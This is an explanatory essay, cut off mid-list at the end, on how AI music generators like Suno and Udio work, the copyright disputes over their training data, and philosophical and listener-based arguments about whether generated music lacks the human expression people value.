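# AI-Generated Music and the Value of Human Artists: The Arguments and the Evidence from Listeners

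## What music generators do, and what "the value of human artists" can mean

A generative music model is a neural network trained on recordings or scores to produce new music, usually from a text prompt. Suno and Udio, the two best-known music generation services, let anyone type a sentence and get back a complete song with lyrics, vocals and instruments. Their users range from hobbyists to Grammy-winning producers, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). People disagree about whether such songs threaten the value of human artists, and they often mean different things by "AI music" and "value".

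### How a prompt becomes a song

Programs have composed music since the middle of the twentieth century, but for most of that time they wrote only notes. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reports that until 2022 researchers concentrated on symbolic generation, in which a program produces sheet music or MIDI, a format that lists which notes to play and when. DeepBach, a system from 2017, wrote chorales in the style of J. S. Bach that were hard to tell from the originals, but people still had to sing them or run them through a synthesiser.

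Suno and Udio produce audio. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that a score may leave out tempo, timing and loudness, but an audio file always contains a performance. So the newer systems do the work of the composer, the singer and the session player, and much of the producer's work.

Music was hard to generate because digital recordings contain so much data. A recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, put the rate at 48,000 numbers a second in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview that predates Suno's current models. At that rate, a song of three and a half minutes takes about ten million numbers for a single channel. Shulman said his team first estimated that good generated music was a couple of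 orders of magnitude out of reach, but then found a way to compress audio very efficiently, which gives the model a far shorter sequence to handle.

Suno's models are autoregressive, meaning they produce a song from start to finish, choosing each small stretch of sound based on the prompt and everything already produced. If *c* is the prompt and *x*₁, *x*₂, … are the successive stretches, training adjusts the model to estimate the probability *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *c*) well. To generate a song, the software draws one stretch after another from those probabilities. The main alternative, diffusion, starts from random noise and cleans up a whole clip over many passes. Shulman said that when most systems made clips of ten or twelve seconds, Suno accepted muddier audio than its competitors had so that its songs would hold together for their full length.

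Suno's engineers also deliberately kept music theory out of the model. It has no built-in list of instruments and no separate channel for the voice. Shulman argued that a model given twelve tones would only ever produce those twelve, whereas Suno's users have made microtonal pieces and trap with a sitar. He conceded that the models do well at country and pop, which he thinks may be because those genres are more formulaic, but make a lot of bad music in other styles. A listening test that covers only one genre may therefore not show how well the models do in others.

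A further stage of training tunes the model to users' preferences. Suno generates two versions of every song a user requests and records signs of which one the user preferred. It then trains the model on those preferences with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Shulman considers this data more important than model size, because music has no right answers to score a model against. A system tuned this way should do well when strangers rate short clips for enjoyment, though its music may lack other qualities.

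For the user all of this takes one line of typing. Shulman walked through what happens with a request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip:

1. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, write lyrics from the cue "road trip".
2. Suno's software expands "1990s hip-hop" into a fuller set of cues about genre and style.
3. The music model takes in the lyrics and the style cues together and puts out sound.

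Shulman admitted that the lyrics will probably miss what the user had in mind, because one line gives so little detail. The user then tries again.

### Where the training music came from

Suno trained its earlier models on tens of millions of songs, including copyrighted works, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. In a court filing of 1 September 2026, the company admitted that it had used a download tool to take training audio from YouTube (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, 2026). Udio had made a similar admission in April in its case against Sony Music (Boles, *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping*, 2026). Udio denies infringement and claims fair use, the US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

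Lerch and colleagues warn that a generative system can memorise individual training samples and reproduce them instead of producing something new. Zachary Bishop, an electronic artist from Iowa who performs as Zanther, typed "Song in the style of Zanther" into Udio in August 2025, and he says about thirty seconds of the result substantially reproduced the chorus of his song *Tidal Wave*. He sued on 4 December 2026, so for now this is one side's account. If he is right, some music presented as machine-composed is copied from a human artist's recording.

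### What the services offer at the end of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Suno replaced all its models with a new generation, v6. The main version and the less predictable v6-wild are for paying subscribers, while the lighter v6-mini is open to everyone. Each can generate up to eight minutes of music at a time, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*. Users can start from text, a voice memo, an image or a video. According to Shulman's *Introducing v6* (2026), they can also edit a song in plain language, such as by asking for a gospel choir in the chorus or changing one word of a lyric, and keep the rest. Suno still refuses direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

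Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on its users' preference data and on music licensed from partners, including Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. The training set contains nothing from Universal or Sony, which are both still suing Suno. The company has retired its older models, including version 3.5, whose music Stammer and colleagues played to their listeners, so published listening studies can describe systems that are no longer available.

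Suno has made it harder to download songs. Under its *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a free account allows seven downloads in total, and the two paid plans allow 20 and 60 a month, with more for sale. Users can still listen and share within Suno without limit, and subscribers who use Suno Studio, its professional production tool, can download their work from it freely. The company says it wants to stop people from exporting music in bulk.

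Udio went further and switched downloads off altogether when it settled with Universal in October 2025. In *A New Era of Music*, Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, called this a significant sacrifice for users. He promised remixes, mashups and songs in the voice and style of artists who give permission. The company plans to offer these in a licensed app called Starstruck, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. In September 2026 Warner's chief executive still described Udio's fan platform as forthcoming, in a staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). Meanwhile people continue to make and stream songs inside the existing service. Universal Music Group (2026) has announced another remix platform with the audio company ElevenLabs. If these products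 catch on, much generated music will have a named human artist attached to it from the start.

### Fully generated, assisted, and in between

A track is fully AI-generated when its composition, performance and sound all come from a model and a person supplies at most a prompt or lyrics. Stammer and colleagues made dozens of clear examples for their experiment. They gave Suno prompts such as "a joyful, bouncy, animated trance song", asked for instrumentals, picked one of the two outputs for each prompt at random and cut it to under a minute.

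AI-assisted music is made by people who use AI for part of the work. For example, a producer might write and sing a song, then generate a backing part with Suno. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that he knows of "tons" of charting songs with small amounts of Suno in them, though he named none. He expects nearly all music to contain some AI before long, much as most of it now goes through pitch correction or digital production. He sells the tool, so he has a stake in that forecast. But the comparison with pitch correction is fair, because few listeners think a tuned vocal stops being the singer's.

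Xania Monet is harder to classify. The name belongs to a poet who had been writing for about ten years when she used Suno to turn her poems into songs, which found an audience. If words were all she contributed, her tracks count as fully AI-generated by the definition above. But she wrote the words, and Shulman describes them as extremely personal, so a listener moved by them is responding at least partly to something a person wanted to say. The same difficulty arises when a user's contribution is musical, such as a melody hummed into a voice memo or the user's own voice for Suno to sing in.

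Researchers do not always agree on what counts as AI-generated music. Stammer and colleagues define it as music that algorithmic systems create "wholly or in collaboration", which covers both a fully generated trance clip and a generated backing part in a producer's track. Someone who tells a pollster that they dislike "AI music" could mean either.

### Four things a machine could threaten

The most obvious meaning is how highly people rate a given piece, but ratings can measure different things. Lerch and colleagues cite a distinction between affective responses (the music changes a listener's mood), hedonic ones (the listener likes it) and aesthetic ones (the listener finds it beautiful or coherent). They also note that inexperienced listeners asked about "quality" may judge the recording instead of the composition. Stammer and colleagues asked separate questions to address the problem.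 Their 178 participants rated how much they liked each excerpt from 1 to 5, then rated nine emotions from 0 to 100, and were told to report what they felt, not what the music seemed to convey. One group also judged whether each excerpt came from a human or an AI. Other researchers ask different questions, and Lerch and colleagues think this inconsistency makes results essentially impossible to compare across studies.

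People also find meaning in a piece, which includes their sense that someone meant to convey something through it. How much a piece means to someone can differ greatly from how highly people rate it. Shulman said he had made two songs with his five-year-old that practically no one else would want to hear, but that were really meaningful to him.

The third meaning is people's attachment to a particular artist or band, more than to any one track. It leads them to wait for an album or travel to a concert, sometimes for an artist whose recent work they don't much like. The fourth is what artists earn from royalties, tickets, session fees and, lately, licences to AI companies.

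Suppose a café that has always played recorded jazz, including an album by a local trio, switches to generated background music. The customers talk over it as before and, if asked, would rate it about as highly as the old playlist. The trio loses its royalties from the café. On Saturday, some of the same customers buy tickets to hear the trio play, because they like these three musicians and want to be in the room with them. Part of the trio's income has fallen, while ratings and attachment have stayed about the same. We can learn very little about meaning from the café, since hardly anyone there was listening for it.

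Unlike the trio, a composer who writes anonymous background tracks for cafés and adverts has no fans to fall back on, so the owner's decision may largely determine how that composer fares. A musician's income could also, in principle, hold up while fans drift away to songs they generated themselves. Warner's artists and songwriters are to share in what Suno's more than two million paying subscribers spend, according to Axios.

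### Three positions, and where they part

People who hold the expression view think music is valuable largely because a person expresses or communicates something through it. Those who hold the sound view think a piece's value depends on how it sounds and what it does for the listener, regardless of who or what made it. Those who hold the third position argue from history that earlier musical machines drew the same complaints and did no lasting harm, so music generators probably won't either.

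One person can hold parts of each position. In one interview with Sequoia Capital, Shulman called the fact that AI made a song "an implementation detail", said that people like music partly because of "the messenger who delivers it", and pointed out that teenagers making beats on laptops had once caused the same fear of a flood of music. These remarks contradict each other less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of value. The positions do conflict on four questions that evidence can help answer.

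- Can listeners tell? Researchers use blind tests, in which nobody tells the listener who or what made the music. If people can't hear a difference, a defender of the expression view has to locate the loss somewhere other than in the sound. That is a perfectly coherent thing to do, but it gives up the claim that machine music is audibly hollow.
- Does knowing change the experience? In a label experiment, listeners hear the same music presented either as human-made or as AI-made. A lower rating under the AI label is called composer bias. Both camps can explain it: to one side it is a prejudice, and to the other it is a correct response to a missing person. The size of the drop therefore matters less than what exactly drops, whether liking, emotion or the sense that someone is speaking.
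- What do people say they want? Surveys can reach attachment and principle, which a one-minute clip cannot. But it costs nothing to tell a pollster that one would never listen to a machine.
- What do people play and pay for? The argument from history leans hardest on this, since "no lasting harm" is a claim about audiences and livelihoods over decades. The share of new uploads that is AI-generated does not answer it, because a track can sit on a streaming service without anyone playing it.

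The four answers may not agree. A listener might fail to tell generated music from human music in a blind test, feel cheated on learning that a song was generated, tell a pollster that musicians deserve protection, and still keep playing a generated playlist.

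## The case that listeners value the person behind the music

People who hold the expression view can set out their case in four steps:

1. Listeners value music partly as someone's expression of what that person has lived through.
2. A generative music model has lived through nothing, so it has nothing of its own to express.
3. Nobody else expresses anything through a fully AI-generated track either.
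4. So the track lacks part of what listeners value, however good it sounds.

The word "partly" makes the argument much easier to defend, because someone who accepts the argument can still love a bass line for its own sake and admit that a generated track has a good one. The conclusion doesn't follow without step 3, which short versions of the argument usually leave out. A piano has no experiences, but nobody thinks that makes piano music empty. The premise about listeners combines the claim that they care about the person, which researchers can test, with the claim that they are right to care, which philosophers have argued about for more than a century.

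### What a person adds: feeling, discovery, achievement

In *What is Art?* (1897), the novelist Leo Tolstoy argued that art conveys feelings from one person to another, as speech conveys thoughts. He gave the example of a boy who tells people about meeting a wolf. The boy's story is art if he relives his fear as he tells it and his listeners come to feel it too. Tolstoy called this infection, and he thought its strength was the only measure of how good a work is as art. In his view, that strength depends on how individual the feeling is, how clearly the artist conveys it and, above all, whether the artist is sincere. He wrote that listeners resist when they sense that a singer feels nothing and only wants to affect them, and that clever technique then puts them off even more.

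On Tolstoy's account, a person listening to an AI-generated ballad has no one to catch a feeling from. But Tolstoy also said that infection with the artist's feeling is a sure sign of real art, and that anyone with unspoiled taste can recognise it. Suppose a woman feels close to whoever wrote a song she hears on the radio, then learns that Suno generated it. Either the song was art after all or her feeling was not a sure sign of art. Tolstoy's followers would do better to drop the claim that infection is a sure sign. They can still say that the song did not unite her with anyone, because there was no one behind it.

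In *The Principles of Art*, the philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1938) thought artists don't start out knowing what they feel. They are aware of some disturbance and find out what it is by putting it into words or notes. An audience that understands the result makes the same discovery. Collingwood contrasted this with arousing emotion, which he compared to a physician giving a patient a drug. The physician chooses the effect in advance and need not undergo it. Any other drug with the same effect would do as well, whereas for someone trying to clarify one particular feeling, "Nothing will serve as a substitute."

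A typical prompt closely fits Collingwood's description of arousing emotion. When Stammer and colleagues asked Suno for a "joyful" trance song, they named the feeling in advance, and either of the two versions would do. Suno also tunes its models on user preferences, which rewards them for their effect on listeners. Collingwood thought a real artist does not aim at that effect.

Collingwood's standard rules out a lot of human work too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics*, he classed most literature and drama as amusement, including most of Shakespeare, though he allowed that a single work could be both amusement and art. Tolstoy was harsher and found almost no sincerity in the upper-class art of his day. So a follower of either man can claim that only some human music has what generated music lacks.

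Collingwood also denied that a work is the same thing as the marks on the page. Some people had pointed out that a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce Shakespeare's text. He replied that an archaeologist who dug up that text in 10,000 years but couldn't read English would not possess Shakespeare's works. The reply is good but limited, because his example involves a reader who can't understand the text. It doesn't settle whether a text with no author counts as a work when the reader understands every word.

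The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in *Artistic Crimes* that, regardless of anyone's feelings, we judge a work partly as an achievement, something a person did under particular constraints. His example was Schubert's "Erlkönig", a setting of a Goethe poem that perhaps fifty other composers set in the nineteenth century. A listener can admire how Schubert handled the poem's three voices, the shrill minor ninths he gave the child crying "Mein Vater", or how he kept the music sinister even in major keys. Nobody can admire driftwood in this way. Borrowing a thought from John Dewey, Dutton imagined learning that a supposed carving was an accident of nature. We could still call it angular or fragile, but we would have to stop calling it witty.

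Another philosopher, Kendall Walton, heard an early draft of Dutton's paper in 1977 and suggested a comparison with the Grand Canyon. If an all-powerful God made the canyon, it was hardly an achievement, because making it was too easy. Many people feel much the same about a song generated in a few seconds.

Dutton left room for machines. He imagined a time when record companies would routinely speed up pianists electronically and credit the engineers, and he said he would not object, provided listeners knew what they were hearing. An openly labelled Suno track would be acceptable by that standard. Listeners could admire Suno's engineers for it, though for a different kind of feat from writing a song. He also insisted that an interest in origins is part of the concept of art, not just a Western habit. Chinese critics may care less about individual artists, he wrote, but that doesn't mean they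 would see no difference between a carved stone and one worn smooth by a brook. If he is right about the concept, listening experiments could neither refute nor support him, and he leaves open how much actual listeners care.

Collins notes in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression* that most philosophers no longer define art as expression. This barely weakens the argument, which only requires expression to be one of the things people value in music. Formalists dispute whether people should value anything beyond the sound.

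### Nick Cave's letter and what other musicians say

In January 2023 a fan sent the songwriter Nick Cave a lyric that ChatGPT had written "in the style of Nick Cave". Cave (2023) replied in *Issue #218* of his newsletter that songs come out of suffering, by which he meant the inner struggle of making something new. "Data doesn't suffer," he wrote. He argued that ChatGPT has been nowhere and endured nothing, so it has no limits of its own to get past. He thought a great song moves listeners because they recognise their own struggle in the songwriter's. Walton's remark about the Grand Canyon rests on a similar idea, that we admire what people make because we know how limited people are.

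Cave said the song "sucks", but that is a judgement about a few verses from an early chatbot and is not evidence about Suno in 2026. He also said that a future system might write a song indistinguishable on the surface from an original, and that it would still be only a replication. That objection would apply however much the technology improved. His emphasis on struggle is harder to accept, since some good songs are written quickly. Dutton describes Schubert writing "Erlkönig" on an autumn afternoon. Cave would probably answer that the struggle can come before the writing.

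Two years later, in *Issue #332* of The Red Hand Files (2025), Cave said his view of AI as an artistic device had softened. His friend Andrew Dominik had made a film for the song "Tupelo" by animating archive photographs with AI, and Cave found it "soulful". He still objected to song generators, which he thinks do away with the artistic process altogether. I think these views are consistent. Dominik had something to say about Elvis Presley and used AI to say it, so step 3 of the argument fails for his film.

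Other musicians also place the value of music in the person who makes it. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, in *DNA, Not AI, Gives Life to Our Songs*, calls music "an intimate conversation between writer and listener". Even Grimes, who has embraced AI-generated music, insisted at a conference in June that humans must still play a central role (Fortune, 2026). A critic in Bearded Gentlemen Music's *Faking the Feeling* (2026) bases the case on a single vocal, by a woman who turned up in the middle of the night to sing about a world falling apart, and argues that only "a specific person on a specific night" could have made it. Musicians have a living to protect, and their statements are better evidence of what music means to the people who make it than of what it means to audiences.

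### Three things people mean by "soulless"

Cave has also called Suno "utterly banal", with "no soul or spirit", according to MusicRadar. People often say such things about generated music, and they can mean at least three things by them.

Some listeners who say AI music lacks soul mean that they can hear something wrong with it. A Hypebot contributor from ColorWorld, which backs music made by humans, heard "no soul behind the vocals" of a track, checked, and found that it was almost entirely AI-generated. That is one correct guess, and we don't know how many generated tracks the same person has enjoyed without suspecting anything. Blind tests across several genres, with current models, could refute this complaint if people who know each genre well rated the generated tracks as highly as the human ones and couldn't tell which were which.

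Others mean that the track has no history behind it. In Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?*, the novelist Deni Ellis Béchard recalls being 17 and hearing his stepfather sing "For What It's Worth" in a kitchen in rural Virginia, playing a guitar he had made. Buffalo Springfield had released the song in 1966 in response to clashes between police and young people in Los Angeles. Béchard asked Suno for a 1960s folk-rock protest song and got one in seconds. He doubted he could have told it from a human recording if he had heard it in a café. But he says he notices the original every time it comes on in a coffee shop, because of its story.

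A blind test can't refute this complaint, because nobody claims to hear the history. Refuting it would require showing either that a person's experience did go into the track, or that listeners who know there is no such person find just as much in the music. Experiments on whether listeners sense an intention behind a piece are relevant to the second possibility. Béchard's example is also less clear than it looks, because half of the story is his own. A stepfather could learn a Suno song and sing it in a kitchen, and thirty years later it might mean as much to the child who heard it.

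The third complaint is moral. A musician writing in Music Is To Blame's *Ayo Technology* (2026) read *The Atlantic*'s investigation into datasets of more than 21 million songs used to train AI. The musician found songs in the datasets that had taken months of work, and describes them as "Frankensteined" with other artists' music. Consent and payment would answer this complaint, and Suno says it trained v6 on licensed recordings. Someone who believes Suno and still calls a v6 track soulless must therefore have a different objection. In *On AI Music*, Tuttle (2026), a songwriter who can't sing and defends using AI, says that artists should get paid and that this has no bearing on whether the output can be art. That seems right, but it also means that licensing can't answer the objection that a song has no one's experience in it.

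Deception is a separate moral complaint. ArtsWave's *When AI Sings the Blues* recounts how its writer, who loves soul music, enjoyed a cover with a beautiful voice and was dismayed to find that the singer was an AI. A clear label would have prevented the dismay, though the writer might then have skipped the song.

Critics often make several of these complaints at once. In August 2026 Pitchfork gave its first 0.0 in almost twenty years to *$tarface*, an album the rapper Tyga made with AI. Tyga had denied using AI, then told *VIBE* that he had used it, but that the vocals were his own and he had written the hooks himself. In KVPR's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026), Pitchfork's news director, Alex Suskind, said that one track reminded him of bad video game music, that Tyga clearly hadn't put in much effort, and that the score was partly a statement about what the album represents. Suskind doesn't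 work on the reviews, so this is an informed guess about the score. Pitchfork already rated Tyga's work poorly, giving his two previous albums an average of 3.6, according to Hypebot's *Who Actually Made This?* (2026). The zero is therefore very weak evidence of which fault Pitchfork objected to.

### Joyce Hatto, whose recordings were other people's

Joyce Hatto was a British pianist with an undistinguished concert career. She fell ill with cancer and withdrew to a small town. In her late sixties and seventies she apparently recorded almost the entire standard piano repertoire for a small label, Concert Artist. The critic Richard Dyer called her "the greatest living pianist that almost no one has heard of", a line that Memex's *Shoot the Pianist* quotes from a newspaper article by Dutton. People believed she had recorded a Beethoven sonata from a wheelchair in the last days before her death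 in 2006.

In February 2007 Brian Ventura put Joyce Hatto's CD of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* into his computer, and iTunes listed the pianist as László Simon. Hurwitz reports in *Will the Real Joyce Hatto Please Stand Up!* that Ventura compared the two recordings and was shocked. A critic for Gramophone then made the same comparison and found that they sounded exactly alike, according to the magazine's *Masterpieces Or Fakes?* (2007). The web page *Joyce Hatto*, which lists the identified recordings, treats every Concert Artist CD in her name as a fake except for one work by Arnold Bax. Whoever made the fakes had slowed down or sped up some of the originals by as much as 20 per cent. Hatto's husband, William Barrington-Coupe, confessed.

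Dutton had described a similar case thirty years earlier in *Artistic Crimes*. A man called Smith is enthralled by a recording of the same Liszt pieces until his friend Jones tells him that engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, and Dutton thought this reaction was right, because Smith had been admiring something no pianist had done.

Real pianists played every note on the Hatto discs, so the case can't show what happens when there is nobody behind the music. An opponent can argue that the sound never changed, so if critics heard depth in the discs one month and not the next, the depth came from the story. But critics who heard expressive playing heard Simon's or another pianist's, and credited the wrong person. The 2007 revelation discredited the claim that a sick woman in her seventies had mastered everything from Liszt to Rachmaninov.

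The Joyce Hatto hoax is embarrassing for people who claim they can hear a performer's life in a performance. Dutton (2007), in *Shoot the Piano Player*, still believed he could hear maturity in Arthur Rubinstein's late recordings, but he conceded that a back story can affect our response "subtly, or perhaps even crudely". Barrington-Coupe evidently understood this. He invented a Holocaust survivor to go with the recordings and gave him a full biography, which also discouraged awkward questions, as the journalist Mark Singer told WNYC Studios.

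In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Irvin (2007) gives a reason to object to a false story even if it can work as well as a true one. We learn what to listen for from the works we trust, Irvin argues, so an undetected fake teaches us false connections. A critic who mistook Simon's playing for Hatto's would have formed wrong ideas about how age and illness affect a pianist.

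### Milli Vanilli and the Velvet Sundown

Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, who performed as the pop duo Milli Vanilli, won the Grammy for Best New Artist in February 1990. Other people had sung on their records. Their producer, Frank Farian, admitted this in November, and the Recording Academy took the award back within days, although the records had not changed.

Defenders of the expression view can point to the outcry as evidence that audiences care whose voice they are hearing. Even if people were angry only about the lie, a lie usually angers people when it concerns something that matters to them. Pop fans had long put up with anonymous session players on records by famous bands, but they minded who was singing.

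In 1991 the actual singers on Milli Vanilli's records released an album as the Real Milli Vanilli, and it was far less successful than the original. Fans who loved the singers' expression could have followed them to the new group, but many seem to have been attached to the two good-looking dancers instead. This is awkward for the expression view, because attachment to an artist can evidently grow out of image as well as expression, and so a loyal following doesn't prove that anyone was expressing themselves in the music.

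The Velvet Sundown, a "band" on Spotify, passed a million monthly listeners in the summer of 2025 before its creators admitted that its music, photos and backstory were AI-generated. In Hypebot's *Fans Love the Music* (2026), Daniel Carucci attributes the backlash to betrayal rather than the quality of the songs. He runs a music company, Tipify, and his article argues for the bond between fans and artists, so he has reason to read it that way. But he is right that a generated track has "no one on the other end" for a fan to thank. The Velvet Sundown had no real singers to credit, unlike Milli Vanilli, whose real singers could be credited once the hoax came out.

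### Feelings made to order

Professional musicians often express feelings they don't have. Schubert was 18 and childless when he wrote the music for the dying boy in "Erlkönig", and nobody who hears it supposes that the singer has lost a son. The vocal described in the Bearded Gentlemen Music essay seems to be Merry Clayton's on "Gimme Shelter". If so, the critic's example of a performance that only one person could have given is by a session singer, hired that night to sing words the Rolling Stones had written. If listeners accept professionals expressing feelings that aren't their own, it isn't obvious why they should reject a machine doing the same.

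Tolstoy had an answer to this. Even if the boy in his example has never met a wolf, his story is still art if he has often been afraid of one and invents the meeting to make others feel that fear. By the same reasoning, a hired songwriter who has been lonely can write about a divorce that never happened. Collingwood, writing about actors, saw no merit in an actress's ability to weep real tears. He cared whether she could make clear, to herself and to the audience, what the tears were about. Clayton could do that with someone else's words. A hack who only wants to make people cry would fail Collingwood's test, and he would have called that person a craftsman. For Dutton this is hardly a problem, because skilful pretending is also an achievement.

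These answers work, but they change the opening premise to the claim that listeners value music partly as something a person has done with what they have felt, imagined or learned to do. This claim is less stirring than Cave's but much easier to defend, because it applies to Schubert at 18 as well as to Cave.

The insincere performer whom nobody catches is still a problem for this view. Tolstoy said that listeners resist when they *feel* that the singer is faking, so a singer who fakes well enough will move them as much as a sincere one. Presumably an AI generator will too, if nobody tells them about it. I think a defender of the view has to accept this and say that such listeners are mistaken about what they are hearing. A man who treasures a love letter may be just as happy if the sender secretly copied it from a book, but he would want to know.

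### A father's death, sung by software

Telisha "Nikki" Jones, the Mississippi poet behind the AI singer Xania Monet, lost her father when she was 8. His death inspired Monet's debut single, "How Was I Supposed to Know?", according to AfroTech. Jones writes the lyrics, adds prompts for speed and instruments, and uses Suno to generate the vocals (Sithathu, 2025). The song helped win her a recording contract after bidding that reached $3 million. The singer Kehlani complained that "the person is doing none of the work", and Monet's manager replied that the heart and soul of the project lay in the lyrics, according to Songfacts' *Xania Monet*.

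Kehlani's complaint is wrong as it stands. In CBS News' *Creator of AI artist says there's "a real person behind Xania"*, Jones says there was "real emotion and soul put into those lyrics", and there is no good reason to doubt her. Like Tolstoy's boy describing a wolf he really met, she was expressing feelings she had experienced, so step 3 of the argument is false for the words of her song.

The singing may still lack a person behind it. Schubert read Goethe's poem and decided how the child should cry out when he set it to music, but no one who understood losing a father decided where the voice should break in Jones's song. Jones calls AI a tool and an instrument, and says that Xania is "an extension of me", as quoted by Stereogum. But a singer's instrument does much less by itself. Fans have also sent letters to Xania, and the CBS interviewer suggested to Jones that they think Xania is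 a real person, as MusicRadar's *Xania is an extension of me* recounts. If so, they are responding to a real death but writing to a singer who doesn't exist.

Most people who use Suno contribute less than Jones, but they can make the same objection, that they have something to express even though the model doesn't. How good the objection is depends on what they did. Someone who types "a sad song about my dad" has done roughly what a customer does when commissioning a song, and we don't normally credit the customer with writing it. The Bearded Gentlemen Music critic goes further, saying that anyone who releases an AI-generated album as a musician is claiming authorship of something they didn't author. That seems too strong. Without singing a note, a woman might generate forty versions of a song about her father, reject thirty-nine because they feel wrong, rewrite a verse, and only then understand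 what she had wanted to say. She would have done much of what Collingwood meant by expression.

Perhaps some human feeling reaches generated music through the training data, since models learn from recordings by people who were heartbroken or in love. Béchard grants that generated music has "a terroir" in this sense, as wine does, but says we can't easily feel the connection. Collingwood would have said that people always express one particular feeling, such as an anger "not quite like any anger" they had felt before, and a blend of millions of songs doesn't express any one person's anger. When a model closely reproduces one artist, as Zachary Bishop alleges Udio did with his chorus, the result may well contain that person's expression. The listener is then in the same position as Hatto's admirers, who were moved by a real musician whose name was not on the recording.

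## The case that only the sound matters

People who think only the sound matters can accept that Nick Cave struggles over his songs. They claim that his struggle isn't part of the music and can't make it better or worse. If they are right, a generated track is no worse for lacking a human artist. The first people to argue for this view were thinking of human composers and poets, long before music generators existed.

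### Hanslick, and two critics of intention

The Viennese critic Eduard Hanslick, in *On the Musically Beautiful* (1854), attacked the idea that music exists to arouse or represent feelings. His main argument was that feelings involve thoughts, which notes without words can't convey. A hopeful person thinks that something good may happen, and a person who longs for something thinks of it as absent. Notes can get faster, louder or higher, and so share the motion of a feeling, but the same motion suits several feelings. Hanslick's example was the aria in which Gluck's Orpheus mourns Eurydice. An eighteenth-century writer had pointed out that the tune would fit just as well if Orpheus were singing that he had found her. Hanslick concluded that the content of music is "tonally moving forms", and that its beauty lies in how the notes relate to one another. According to Wilfing's *Tonally moving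 forms*, philosophers still use his ideas to explain how wordless music relates to emotion.

Hanslick might not have approved of AI music generators such as Suno. He compared music to a kaleidoscope, but added that music comes directly from a creative mind, whereas the kaleidoscope is only a clever mechanical toy. A modern defender of the view that only the sound matters can answer that Hanslick was describing where beautiful music came from in 1854, which is a separate question from what makes it beautiful.

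The critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley made a similar distinction for poems. They granted that a poem's cause is a "designing intellect" (Literariness, *Key Theories of Wimsatt and Beardsley*, 2018), but argued in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946) that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. In their view, a successful poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do, and learning the intention behind a failed poem doesn't improve it.

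Applied to songs, this argument counts against some defenders of AI music as much as against its critics. Telisha Jones's grief for her father would make her Xania Monet single no better or worse. But Wimsatt and Beardsley were writing about how to judge a work's success, and a fan who wants to know what Jones was trying to tell people may not be judging the song.

### Sad music without a sad composer

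Most listeners hear emotions such as sadness in music, not only moving forms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Western Philosophy of Music*, the strongest form of the expression theory holds that a piece is sad only if its composer was sad while writing it. The philosophers Peter Kivy and Stephen Davies argued that music can be sad even if its composer wasn't. Davies got the idea as a student in Australia, from a television advertisement for Hush Puppies shoes that featured a basset-hound. The dog looks sad, but nobody thinks it feels sad. Davies (2021), in *Artistic expression*, suggests that works of art may also present the appearance of an emotion, as masks and willow trees do.

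A slow funeral march whose melody sinks, pauses, and sinks further resembles the way sad people move slowly, speak quietly and let their shoulders drop. Listeners hear the likeness, perhaps without noticing, and so they hear the march as sad. This explanation depends on how the notes move and how people hear them, not on what the composer felt. A mask made in a factory looks as sad as one carved by hand, and if a program produces the same notes, its march is likewise just as expressive of sadness, even though nobody has expressed anything through it.

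A defender of the expression view can accept all of this and still say that people want somebody to have expressed something. The theory can also explain sadness in general by pointing to a drooping line, but it's hard to see how such a line could distinguish homesickness from regret. It also isn't obvious why a mere appearance of emotion should move anyone, since people cry at songs but hardly ever at willows. Davies thinks expressiveness is valuable because it helps us understand emotions and contributes to a satisfying whole. That may be a good reason to value sad music, but it doesn't explain why a lonely listener feels that a song is speaking to her. Some philosophers say that listeners imagine a person who has the feelings in the music. Listeners could presumably do the same with a generated track.

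*The Philosophy of Music*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that most philosophers of music write about instrumental music, even though song is probably the most common kind of music in the world. This leaves another gap in the argument, which matters more for Suno's songs than for Chopin's piano music. A falling melody can sound sad without anyone being sad, but a voice that sings "I lost my father" seems to be telling us something, and in a fully AI-generated song it may not be true of anyone.

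### How David Cope's program recombined Bach

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested the view that only the sound matters more or less by accident. In 1980 he had a commission for an opera and had already spent the money on his family, but he couldn't compose anything. He started a program, which he named Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), to compose in his own style. He found that he couldn't define his style, so he turned to the styles of composers he had studied since childhood.

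An early version of Cope's program followed rules of harmony and wrote Bach-style chorales at the level of a mediocre second-year student, according to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*. So Cope had the program work from Bach's own scores. According to Slate's *I'll Be Bach* (2010), he typed in hundreds of chorales, giving each note five values: pitch, duration, volume, starting time and voice.

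Cutting up scores and shuffling the pieces isn't enough. It works in a dice game attributed to Mozart, because the composer wrote the game's 176 bars to be interchangeable. With eleven possible throws for each of sixteen bars, the game allows 11¹⁶ pieces, or about 46 quadrillion. But when Cope, in *Recombinant Music* (1991), shuffled the beats of two ordinary Mozart sonatas, he got "musical gibberish". EMI avoided this in three steps:

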